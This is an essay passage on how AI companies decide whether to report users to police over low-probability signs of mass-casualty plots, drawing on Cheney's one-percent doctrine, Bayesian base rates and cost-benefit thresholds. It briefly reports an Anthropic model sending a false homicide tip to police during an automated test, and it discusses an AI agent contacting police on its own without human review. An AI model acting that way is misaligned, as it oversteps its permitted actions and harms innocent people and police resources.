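# Low-Probability Catastrophic Threats and the One-Percent Doctrine in AI Reporting

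## What is the one-percent problem in AI reporting?

The one-percent problem in AI reporting is how to respond when a conversation with an AI system weakly suggests that someone may be planning a mass-casualty attack, such as a school shooting, a bombing or the use of a biological weapon. The evidence is usually thin, but the possible harm is very large. Providers, the companies that run AI systems, can review what their users write. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, already make referrals, meaning that they report users to the police on their own initiative. People still disagree about how likely an attack has to be before a referral is right. The "one percent" comes from American counter-terrorism policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

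A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. On Monday a user asks a chatbot how many people a concert hall in his city holds when sold out. On Tuesday he asks how the locks on its emergency exits work. On Thursday he asks how the gunman in a well-known attack on a music venue got inside. He makes no threat, mentions no weapon and gives no reason for asking. He could be a thriller writer, the hall's new safety officer, a frightened ticket holder or someone who means to attack the hall. Suppose the AI, or an employee who reads the exchange, puts the chance of a real plot at one in a hundred.

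Suppose there are a hundred such users, of whom ninety-nine are innocent and one is a plotter. If the provider reports them all, it gives the police the names and private messages of ninety-nine innocent people, and detectives will visit some of them. The report may stop the plotter, but officers may also visit him, find nothing illegal and leave. If the provider reports no one, the ninety-nine never learn that anyone had doubts about them, and the plotter carries on. He may lose his nerve, or a friend may notice something. If neither happens, people die even though the provider had his messages.

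### When to act, and how strongly

The one-percent doctrine dates from November 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney heard in a White House Situation Room briefing that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to the account journalist Ron Suskind read on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a one-percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

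That sentence makes two claims, which need separate arguments. The first is that a very low probability of catastrophe is enough to trigger action. The second is that the response should be as strong as it would be if the catastrophe were certain. Cheney was saying that the difference between one percent and a hundred did not matter when choosing a response, not that the probability was really higher than one percent.

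One can easily accept the claim about when to act and reject the claim about how strongly to act. The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*, pointed out that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases that they have much less than a one-percent chance of catching. He then imagined a doctor who hears that a patient has had a sore throat and fatigue for months, puts the likelihood of cancer at one percent or more, and orders chemotherapy because further tests would take too long. A one-percent chance of cancer is a good reason to order the tests, and the doctor is absurd because he skips them.

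For the user who asked the concert-hall questions, the equivalent of a test might be having a human reviewer take a second look, or replying to ask what he is working on. The equivalent of chemotherapy is giving the police his name, as one would after reading a confession.

AI companies already act on probabilities well below one percent when the action is mild. In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic recommends imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. This treats Claude's replies as more like policies than individual choices. Anthropic writes that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. A refusal deprives the other 999 users of an answer, but referring each of them would do much more harm, so the same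 odds can justify a refusal without justifying a referral.

OpenAI has gone further by restricting some subjects without judging whether the individual user is dangerous. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct how an attacker got his weapons, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*. It will also withhold practical information about security systems from teenagers, even when a question looks harmless. Under those rules the Thursday question might get a less detailed answer whoever asked it, and the Tuesday question might too if the account belonged to a teenager.

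### Who decides

When people talk about "the AI calling the police", they tend to conflate separate decisions made by a detector, a provider's staff and an AI agent.

A detector is software that scans conversations and flags some of them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material) among the company's tools. Flagging a conversation does not alert anyone outside the company. A stranger may read messages that the user thought were private, but this loss of privacy is small enough to justify flagging on quite weak evidence.

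The provider's staff decide whether to refer the case. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged messages with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

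An arrest in Florida in autumn 2026 shows the same sequence at Anthropic. *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, a Tom's Hardware article, describes the arrest report. According to that report, Anthropic monitors chats for threatening content and can pass them to human reviewers depending on severity, and in this case the review team contacted law enforcement. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) divides the sequence into four steps (a system flags, a person reads, that person decides, somebody calls) and treats each as a decision the company should explain. He objects that Anthropic's policies state what it may do but not who does it, how fast, or at what threshold.

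An AI company may flag a user's conversations without reporting them to the police. OpenAI's safety team flagged a user's conversations about gun violence, and that user later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia. Business Today reported in *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* that the company did not alert the police because the conversations fell short of its threshold.

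An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for instance by sending email. If the chatbot in the constructed case had access to the user's mail, it could write to the police itself on Thursday evening, before any employee had read the conversation. This differs from a provider's referral because it removes the employee's review. It also raises the question of whether an AI's role includes preventing harm. Anthropic forbids Claude to assist in a bioweapons attack, but it states that this does not direct Claude always to act to prevent one. Claude also need not behave as the last line of defence, since Anthropic and the businesses that build on its model can have their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* takes a similar position. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which OpenAI does not want its models to pursue autonomously. These general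 statements don't settle what an agent should do about a suspected plot, but both companies distinguish between refusing to help with harm and acting to stop it.

The three parties can rightly respond differently to the same one-percent estimate. One percent may be ample reason to raise a flag, but it is a much weaker reason to make a referral. If an agent acts alone on the estimate, nobody else can catch its mistake.

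### Ten thousand users

To see where a figure like "one in a hundred" could come from, suppose that 10,000 people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. Ten is surely far too many, but it keeps the numbers whole. The *base rate* is the share of all users who are plotters, before anyone looks at evidence about a particular user. Here it is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose a detector scans everything. It flags eight of the ten plotters, so its *sensitivity*, the share of plotters it flags, is 80 percent. It also flags about 799 of the 9,990 innocent users, because innocent people ask about locks and crowds too. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of innocent users it flags, is therefore 8 percent.

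| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent users | 799 | 9,191 | 9,990 |
| Total | 807 | 9,193 | 10,000 |

The *precision* of the flags is the share of them that concern a real plot, which here is 8 out of 807, or just under 1 percent. The detector catches 80 percent of plotters, but a user it flags is still about 99 percent likely to be innocent. Anyone who mistakes the 80 percent for the chance that a flagged user is a plotter overstates that chance by a factor of about eighty.

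A *likelihood ratio* measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the person is a plotter than if not. Plotters get a flag 80 percent of the time and innocent users 8 percent of the time, so the ratio for a flag is 10. To update an estimate, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

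The odds before the flag are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 999, which is again a chance of just under 1 percent. The flag raises the probability of a plot about tenfold, but a plot is still unlikely because plots were so rare to begin with. If only one user in 100,000 were a plotter, the same flag would leave the chance at about one in 10,000, even though the messages would look the same to the reviewer.

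More evidence can move the estimate further. Suppose a flagged user then asks where the hall's guards stand, and that half of the flagged plotters ask this but only one in twenty of the flagged innocent users do. The ratio is 10 again, four plotters and about forty innocent users remain, and the chance of a plot rises to roughly 9 percent. But the rate for innocent users has to be measured among those already flagged, and a safety officer who has asked about crowds and exits is quite likely to ask about guards as well. If half of the flagged innocent users ask, the ratio is 1 and the question doesn't change the estimate. A run of suspicious questions is therefore often weaker evidence than it seems, since one innocent purpose can explain all of them.

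Evidence can also make a plot less likely, as it would if the user had mentioned on Monday that he was writing an evacuation plan. The chance would not fall to zero, because a plotter could write the same sentence. Anthropic tells Claude to consider this kind of context, and adds that a person who gives a false reason bears at least part of the responsibility for what follows.

The number of reports a company makes is not enough to calculate any of these quantities. OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo (2026) observed in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline to compare them with. Calculating the precision of those referrals would require knowing how many concerned a real plot, and calculating the sensitivity of the whole process would also require knowing how many plots it missed.

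### Threats, suspected plans and general interest

Flagged conversations can differ greatly. In some, the user explicitly threatens to hurt someone. The woman in the Florida case wrote that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and a message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Florida law makes it a second-degree felony to send, post or transmit a written threat of a mass shooting in a way that lets another person view it, and Tom's Hardware notes that this wording may cover a chatbot conversation. A reviewer who reads such a threat can report it without inferring a hidden plan.

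Still, an explicit threat does not show how likely an attack is. The sheriff said the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. A San Francisco user wrote in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and he named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He told a local newspaper that he was joking. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest him.

When a user is suspected of planning an attack but has not announced it, reviewers have to infer the intention from a pattern of messages. OpenAI acknowledges that a message that seems harmless alone can look more worrying within a long conversation or across several, and that a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack that is nonetheless imminent. The company says it keeps its referral criteria flexible for that reason. Flexibility may let it catch a plotter who is careful about what he types, but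 it also gives reviewers more room to infer a plan that doesn't exist.

General interest in violence is by far the widest of these categories. It includes people who ask about the news, write fiction, study history, argue about politics, or are angry or afraid. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to allow factual, historical and educational discussion of violence but leave out detailed instructions that could help someone commit it.

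Each of the concert-hall questions, read alone, shows general interest. Together they amount at most to a suspected plan. The Claude conversations known to have reached the police since August 2026 are a poor guide to such a case because they largely involved explicit threats. The concert-hall user has threatened nobody, and the only reason to report him is an inference that would be wrong 99 times in 100.

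## When do AI companies report users to the police now?

OpenAI reports a user when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to inform the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Neither company gives a probability, so outsiders have to infer how sure reviewers must be from the procedure OpenAI has described, a handful of figures and the cases that have reached the news.

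### How OpenAI reaches a decision

Under the procedure OpenAI described in April 2026, the case of the man who asked about the concert hall would go through three stages before OpenAI reported him to the police. In the first stage, software automatically flags accounts and conversations that may break the company's rules, based on what people write and how they behave on ChatGPT.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material in context and must decide both whether the user broke the rules and whether he may commit violence. The answers can differ. Someone who gets ChatGPT to help him write a threatening letter has broken the rules even if he would never hurt anyone, while the concert-hall user may intend to attack without having broken any. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to close the account immediately and may close the user's other accounts too, though he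 can appeal. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases more deeply, and only when there are signs of serious real-world harm. Its investigators assess the overall level of risk using "structured criteria", which in risk assessment normally means a fixed list of factors, so that different people ask the same questions about a case. OpenAI's description does not list the factors. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases, and the company notifies the police if it concludes that the risk is imminent and credible.

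Each stage discards cases, so a user who reaches the last one should be far more likely to be dangerous than one the software has just flagged. In the example of the 10,000 users, just under 1 percent of the flags concerned a real plotter. If reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the innocent users and kept all eight plotters, the figure would rise to about 9 percent. If investigators then did equally well, it would reach about 50 percent. They would probably do worse, because the innocent users who got past the reviewers would be the ones who looked most like plotters. The share of referred users who are real plotters can therefore vary widely depending on how well reviewers and investigators do their jobs, and OpenAI has released no figures on that.

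### The change announced in February 2026

OpenAI used to look for more explicit evidence of a plan. In June 2025 it closed the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker without telling the police. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", because there may be a risk of imminent violence even if a user doesn't discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. If OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police under the new criteria.

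O'Leary did not claim that the old criteria strictly required all three details. Even so, a reviewer who needs evidence of planning has to find at least the outline of a plan in the conversation, while one who needs evidence of risk can infer it from, say, a fixation on past attacks or growing anger at a former school, even if the user never writes down what he intends to do.

The letter is dated 26 February 2026, but O'Leary wrote that the new criteria came from work with outside experts "several months" earlier, so OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the attack that month. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodic checks on the thresholds at which the company's software flags possible violence, but she didn't give values for those thresholds.

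OpenAI's staff had already been arguing about when to call the police. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper summarising a Wall Street Journal report, employees from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to settle the question by reviewing about ten cases. The investigations team wanted to call the police far more often, while the legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company noted that officers arriving unannounced can distress young people and their families.

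OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a shooting with ChatGPT's help. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, although he had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. According to Mint, employees know of no violence by him since.

The Texas teenager had given OpenAI a target and an apparent means, so a lack of detail can't have been the main obstacle to reporting him. The doubt was presumably about whether he meant it. The February change deals with users who leave out details, and it is hard to tell whether it would change the decision about a user who supplies plenty of detail and calls it a fantasy. The change matters more for the concert-hall user, who has mentioned no weapon or date. Under the new criteria, those gaps no longer rule out a referral.

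### From 15 a year to 200 in three months

The Wall Street Journal's sources put OpenAI's referrals at roughly 15 to 30 a year around the time of that meeting. OpenAI reported more than 200 for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

The looser criteria may not explain the whole increase. The older number comes from unnamed people cited by a newspaper, and the newer one from a company facing lawsuits for having reported too little, so they may not count the same things. ChatGPT may also have had more users, or better detection software. But a rise this large is difficult to explain by counting methods alone, and one would expect an increase after OpenAI relaxed its rules.

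OpenAI published the newer figure on 30 October 2026 with almost no detail. According to Rijo, the company did not disclose which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to an arrest or charge, or how many concerned threats to particular people rather than broader plots. Bot Mutiny, in *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), adds that outsiders cannot check the number and that OpenAI has not defined the "warning signs" its systems look for.

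OpenAI claimed that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, both of which Rijo describes. In one, the Brazilian authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The other is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Neither is clearly a mass-casualty plot, so one shouldn't read the 200 as a count of suspected massacres. The Brazilian case also falls outside the quarter in question. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested around 20 June, and OpenAI's report came earlier still.

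More information may come in OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, which the company has promised for early 2027. The report is due to cover July to December 2026, with an update every six months after that. OpenAI has promised to include "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to any particular measure.

### Police requests and Anthropic's rules

Unlike a referral, a data request begins with the police, who normally need a warrant or some other legal process to get a user's records. Companies publish more about requests than about referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content between January and June 2026, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. It also lists 126,597 reports that OpenAI made to the American clearing house for child exploitation, but gives no equivalent figure for violence.

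In the quarter after those 28 emergency requests, OpenAI made over 200 referrals. It now seems to contact the police about violence much more often than the police contact it in an emergency.

Anthropic's published numbers could easily mislead readers. Tom's Hardware reports that the company listed no emergency requests for the second half of 2025, but that this count excludes any referrals the company made without being asked.

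Anthropic also uses different wording for requests and for disclosures in general. It generally insists on valid legal process for government data requests and may reject requests that are too broad or vague, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Anthropic makes an exception for emergencies that could lead to imminent physical harm or death. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, a Polish news report, gives a fuller version of the text, which says Anthropic must also believe that prompt disclosure might prevent the harm.

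The privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026 is broader. As Tom's Hardware quotes it, Anthropic may disclose data to law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm does not have to be imminent, and damage to a building could qualify. The emergency exception covers responses to requests, so the privacy policy seems the better guide to what Anthropic allows itself to disclose without being asked.

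The American Prospect reported in September that Anthropic also tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" and that its security team routinely reports threats to police departments around the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). If that is right, the few Anthropic cases in the news are only some of those it has reported.

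### The known cases

The newest of these cases is from South Korea. On 24 November 2026 a man in his forties lost his temper with Claude and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Moon (2026), in *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*, reports that Anthropic immediately passed his messages and user information to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. They traced him through his IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and searched his flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, but found no explosives. The man told them he had been swearing at the AI as a joke, and the officers decided on the spot that he posed no danger.

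Moon wrote that the police were still considering whether he could face charges, since he had made the threat to a chatbot and not in public. A day later the police said the case was closed, according to The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*.

| Conversation | Who contacted whom | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, by summer 2025 | OpenAI to law enforcement | Unknown | Mint |
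| Florida, March 2026 | OpenAI to the FBI | Guilty plea, eight years' probation | Tom's Hardware |
| Brazil, by June 2026 | OpenAI to the FBI to Brazil's justice ministry | 54 days in custody; he denies guilt | Rijo |
| San Antonio, 11 August 2026 | Unknown source to the FBI to local police | Felony charge | Tom's Hardware |
| San Francisco, 14 August 2026 | Anthropic to local police | No arrest or charge by 4 September | Freedom Bunker |
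| Lee County, Florida, 26 September 2026 | Anthropic to local police | Felony charge | Tom's Hardware |
| South Korea, 24 November 2026 | Anthropic to the FBI to Korean police | Search of his home, no danger found | Moon |

The Florida case from March is the clearest example of a referral that led to a conviction. Darren Zhou, 25, had told ChatGPT in detail how he would abduct, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them and the company told the FBI, which informed investigators in Palm Beach, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian article based on a report in the German newspaper Bild. Zhou pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill. His sentence forbids him to contact the woman or own a gun. The plea does not show that he would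 have carried out the threats.

The San Antonio case may not belong on the list. A man there faces a felony charge and bail of $250,000 for allegedly threatening, in an AI chat, to shoot children at an elementary school, according to WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that he was using an Anthropic chatbot and that the FBI alerted the local police, but not who alerted the FBI. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but a relative or friend who saw the chat could have done it. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). That tip is not on the list because no employee decided to send it.

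In two of the cases, the user threatened Anthropic itself. The San Francisco man wrote that he had its chief executive "in his sights", and the Korean man named its headquarters. A company may well take threats against its own staff more seriously than threats against strangers. It also knows more about threats against its staff, such as whether the same person has written before. Two cases are too few to show such a bias, especially as journalists are more likely to hear about a threat to a famous company.

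The police may also see less of a conversation than the reviewer did. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the FBI received Claude's replies or the earlier part of the exchange in the Korean case. Missing text could matter a great deal in judging whether someone was joking or playing a role.

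Every confirmed referral in the table came from OpenAI or Anthropic, but most referrals never become public, so the table doesn't show how often Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI make them. A company can also have people review users' material for reasons unrelated to safety. Business Today reports that human contractors for Microsoft's Copilot image editor could see users' prompts and photos, some of them disturbing or potentially illegal, but their job was to check the accuracy of the AI's edits, not to flag the content.

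### Do the rules imply a probability?

"Imminent" describes when the violence would happen, not how likely it is. The companies seem to apply even this timing requirement loosely, if at all. Anthropic told the San Francisco police about the threat to its chief executive four days after it was made, and the Korean police arrived eight days after the bomb threat.

"Credible" is closer to a probability, but it can describe either a threat that a sensible person would not dismiss or one that a sensible person would believe. A one-percent chance of a massacre might meet the first standard but would certainly fail the second. OpenAI's flexible criteria are vaguer still, since they allow for a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the test is whether disclosure is "reasonably necessary". If the possible harm were bad enough, a reviewer could in good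 faith decide that a 1 percent chance meets that test, while a more cautious colleague might require 50 percent.

The known cases offer only a little guidance. Anthropic reported the Korean man based on an angry message, which suggests that it does not wait until an attack is probable. But he had made an explicit threat, which can itself be a crime. The concert-hall user has made no threat, so even a company that reports threats quickly could decide not to report him.

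Figures on the outcomes of OpenAI's referrals would give a much better idea of how likely a plot must be before the company reports a user. If the referrals had, on average, a 1 percent chance of concerning a real plot, 200 of them would include about two real plots and 198 false alarms. If the average were 50 percent, there would be about 100 of each. In either case, the lowest probability at which the company reports anyone would be below the average. OpenAI's claim that its referrals are disrupting "violent plots" is compatible with both averages.

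## Is a one-percent chance of catastrophe enough to act on?

A one-percent chance of a massacre can justify calling the police, provided a mistaken call does far less harm than a correct one prevents. Cheney's remark did not include this condition. He was thinking about a nuclear weapon, and almost any mistake seems minor compared with a nuclear attack.

### The briefing behind the doctrine

CIA director George Tenet gave the November 2001 briefing to Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. According to intelligence reports, bin Laden had met a Pakistani scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, around a campfire in Kandahar. Suskind told the story in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, and TIME summarised it when introducing an extract titled *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*. Mahmood belonged to an Islamist group called Ummah Tameer-e-Nau.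 According to a 2008 review by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in the London Review of Books, a Libyan informant had told the CIA that the group once asked whether Libya wanted help building nuclear weapons. Officials wondered whether the group had made al-Qaeda the same offer.

Cheney called this a "low-probability, high-impact event" and wanted a new way of dealing with it. In the passage Suskind read on PBS NewsHour, Cheney followed the sentence about treating one percent as a certainty with "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence." In American civil courts, a preponderance of the evidence means that something is more likely than not, so Cheney was lowering the threshold for action from above 50 percent to 1 percent.

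His remark concerned specific scientists and a specific weapon, but the doctrine soon became broader. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind describes a rule that guided American policy for years and made "mere suspicion" the threshold. Benjamin Friedman, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, quoted another version in a 2008 article for the magazine *Regulation*. It applies to any one-percent chance of terrorists getting a weapon of mass destruction. According to the same quotation, there had already been a small chance of that "for some time", so it is hard to see when a government following this version could ever stop acting on it.

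The suspicion about al-Qaeda was well founded. Before the attacks, its weapons researcher had asked his superiors about getting nuclear information from "our Pakistani friends", and they turned to Mahmood, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In January 2002, Tenet told Congress that the United States had found diagrams of nuclear weapons in a suspected al-Qaeda house in Kabul. The Nautilus Institute's *Al Qaeda's Nuclear Program* records that the CIA described them as crude. Al-Qaeda wanted a bomb, but having a crude diagram is far from having a bomb. A chatbot user may likewise want to attack a concert hall but have no means of doing it, and a single figure for "the chance of a plot" can hide the difference between intent and ability.

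### When a report is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a user is planning an attack. Let *B* be the harm that a report averts, on average, if he is, and *C* the harm that it does if he isn't. The expected benefit of a report is then *pB* and its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, so the report is worth making when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The fraction on the right is the reporting threshold. It equals one percent exactly when *B* is 99 times *C*. For the hundred users who asked about the concert hall, the benefit of reporting the one plotter would then equal the total harm of reporting the ninety-nine innocent people.

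Suppose an attack would kill eight people and a report would stop it one time in four. *B* is then two lives. To measure *C* in lives too, one can ask how many people it would be acceptable to report wrongly to save one life. Someone who answers "a thousand" values the harm of a false report at a thousandth of a life, and someone who answers "fifty" values it at a fiftieth.

| Harm of one false report (*C*) | Reporting threshold when *B* is two lives |
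|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of a life | 0.05% |
| 1/50 of a life | 1% |
| 1/10 of a life | 4.8% |
| 1/2 of a life | 20% |

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016), in *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism*, suggests breakeven analysis for security problems in which costs or benefits are hard to specify. Here that means working out how bad a false report would have to be before reporting at one percent became a mistake. In this example, the answer is about a fiftieth of a life. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein's earlier work on the method, mentions one possible benchmark, the value of a statistical life, which American regulators use to weigh small risks of death against money. In 2014 that value was about $9 million, so a fiftieth of it was about $180,000.

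So if the other assumptions hold, anyone who thinks a wrongly reported person suffers, on average, less than $180,000 worth of harm should be willing to report at one percent. That condition seems quite easy to meet when the usual result is an awkward conversation with detectives. The simple arithmetic supports low thresholds, and a critic of Cheney has no good reason to deny it. Friedman, a severe critic, accepts that a small chance of catastrophe can justify expensive defences.

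The same formula gives a high threshold for a criminal conviction. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, *C* is ten times *B*, and a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. A jury and a reviewer could therefore agree on the probability, given the same evidence, and both be right to act differently.

### Where the simple rule goes wrong

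In the imaginary population of 10,000 users with ten plotters, each user has a 0.1 percent chance of being a plotter before anyone reads a message. That is above the 0.05 percent threshold in the first row of the table, so a provider applying that threshold should send the police its entire customer list, even if it has no detector.

The mistake is to treat *B* and *C* as fixed. A list of 10,000 names would be nearly useless to the police, who could not stop one plot in four by working through it. *B* depends on how much attention officers can give each report, which depends on how many they receive. Suppose that more reports cut the chance of stopping an attack from one in four to one in forty. *B* then falls from two lives to a fifth of a life. If a false report does harm equal to a fiftieth of a life, the threshold rises from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. A company that lowers its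 threshold because the formula seems to permit it can therefore send so many reports that the lower threshold is no longer justified.

*C* can grow too. Overworked officers are more likely to mishandle a visit, and a company known for reporting people freely may frighten users it never reports. An extra report can also take time away from a better one a detective already has. The provider should count that lost time as a harm even when the extra report is correct.

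The formula also compares reporting a user only with doing nothing, but a provider usually has other options. If it reports all hundred concert-hall users and each false report does harm equal to a fiftieth of a life, it saves two lives on average and does harm worth 1.98 lives, for a net gain of 0.02. If a reviewer first checks the cases and correctly clears ninety of the ninety-nine innocent users, the net gain rises to 1.82 lives, before subtracting the burden of the review. Even if the reviewer also wrongly cleared the plotter one time in four, the gain would still be 1.32. Reporting everyone therefore passes the formula's test but is a much worse choice than checking first.

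### Precaution on both sides

Environmental lawyers had been arguing about a similar rule, the precautionary principle, for decades before Cheney's briefing. Under its weak form, governments need not wait for scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures against serious harm. Under its strong form, they should regulate an activity unless its proponents can show that it is safe.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. If regulators must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, they can neither approve a new drug, which could injure patients, nor delay it, which could leave patients to die. Similarly, a provider applying the principle to the concert-hall user could not ignore him, because he might attack the hall. It could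 not report him either, because armed officers might misread a movement at his door and shoot him.

Sunstein thinks people can still feel that the principle gives them clear instructions because they look at only some of the risks. One cause is what he calls probability neglect, in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and lose sight of how unlikely it is. Another, he says, is that some dangers come to mind more easily than others. Air crashes worry the public far more than heat waves do. A reviewer can easily picture a massacre in a concert hall, but would have to work to picture ninety-nine separate strangers answering questions from the police.

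In his 2016 article, Sunstein applies the argument to both sides of the dispute over surveillance. Cheney's admirers want precautions against attacks, while admirers of Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, want precautions against the loss of privacy. Sunstein thinks each side focuses on one set of risks and should weigh both. He adds that some reasons for surveillance should be off limits, such as punishing free speech or prying into people's private lives. For a provider, this would mean that a reviewer could not use a one-percent suspicion of a plot as a pretext for reporting someone whose politics they dislike.

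Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, found the strong form of the principle in the case for invading Iraq. The Bush and Blair governments argued that Saddam Hussein had to prove he had no weapons of mass destruction, whereas previously others had to find them. The concert-hall user would face a similar burden if a provider required him to show he was not planning an attack. Even a contract for a thriller would not prove this, since thriller writers can be violent too.

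Stern and Wiener don't oppose precaution in itself, but they want officials to assess the "full portfolio" of risks, including those a measure increases as well as those it reduces. They observe that policies meant to miss fewer real threats generally lead to more action against imaginary ones, such as a needless war. They also warn that terrorists adapt to get round new measures. If plotters learned that a chatbot company reported people at a one-percent threshold, the careful ones could stop using the chatbot, while innocent users would keep asking about locks and crowds. *B* would shrink again, this time because there would be fewer plotters left to catch.

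### Action cut loose from analysis

Waldron objects that the doctrine removes the reason to keep investigating. Ordinarily, an official reasons that the government must respond in a certain way if something has happened, then tries hard to find out whether it has. Under the doctrine, the smallest significant chance is enough to require the response. Waldron applies this to torture in the London Review of Books. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for a prisoner who certainly knows where a nuclear bomb is ticking. If a one-percent chance counts as certainty, the exception also covers a prisoner who probably knows nothing. By the same reasoning, a provider that would want an armed raid on a known plotter would also have to want one on the concert-hall user.

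Officials would also lose their means of choosing between threats. Waldron retells an episode from Suskind's book in which the authorities suspected al-Qaeda of hiding messages about targets in digital pictures. Soldiers flooded Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, though the suspicion turned out to be almost baseless. A detective with a hundred referrals needs to know how probable each one is to decide which to investigate first, but the doctrine tells her to treat every one-percent suspicion as a certainty.

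In practice, officials do choose among threats, but on other grounds. Bertram (2008) remarked in *The one per cent doctrine* that the American government never applied the doctrine to climate change, although even a determined sceptic must put the chance of man-made warming above one in a hundred.

Cost-benefit critics object to the size of the response. In Friedman's insurance example, one should pay at most $100 to prevent a one-percent chance of losing $10,000, but someone who treats the loss as certain will pay up to $10,000. He thinks this kind of error made the Iraq war and a $600 billion defence budget look sensible. He also gives cases in which a precaution did harm. In one, security checks meant to exclude the rare spy slowed the hiring of applicants with relatives in the Middle East, which deprived intelligence agencies of the people they most needed. John Mueller and Mark Stewart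 have applied the same kind of test to American counter-terrorism spending.

*Cheney shaped US like no other VP. Until he didn't* (Tandon, 2025), written when Cheney died that November, reports that both major American parties now largely reject his views. The Iraq war did much to change their minds, though, and its ruinous results are weak evidence about whether a company should call the police.

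### The defenders' best case

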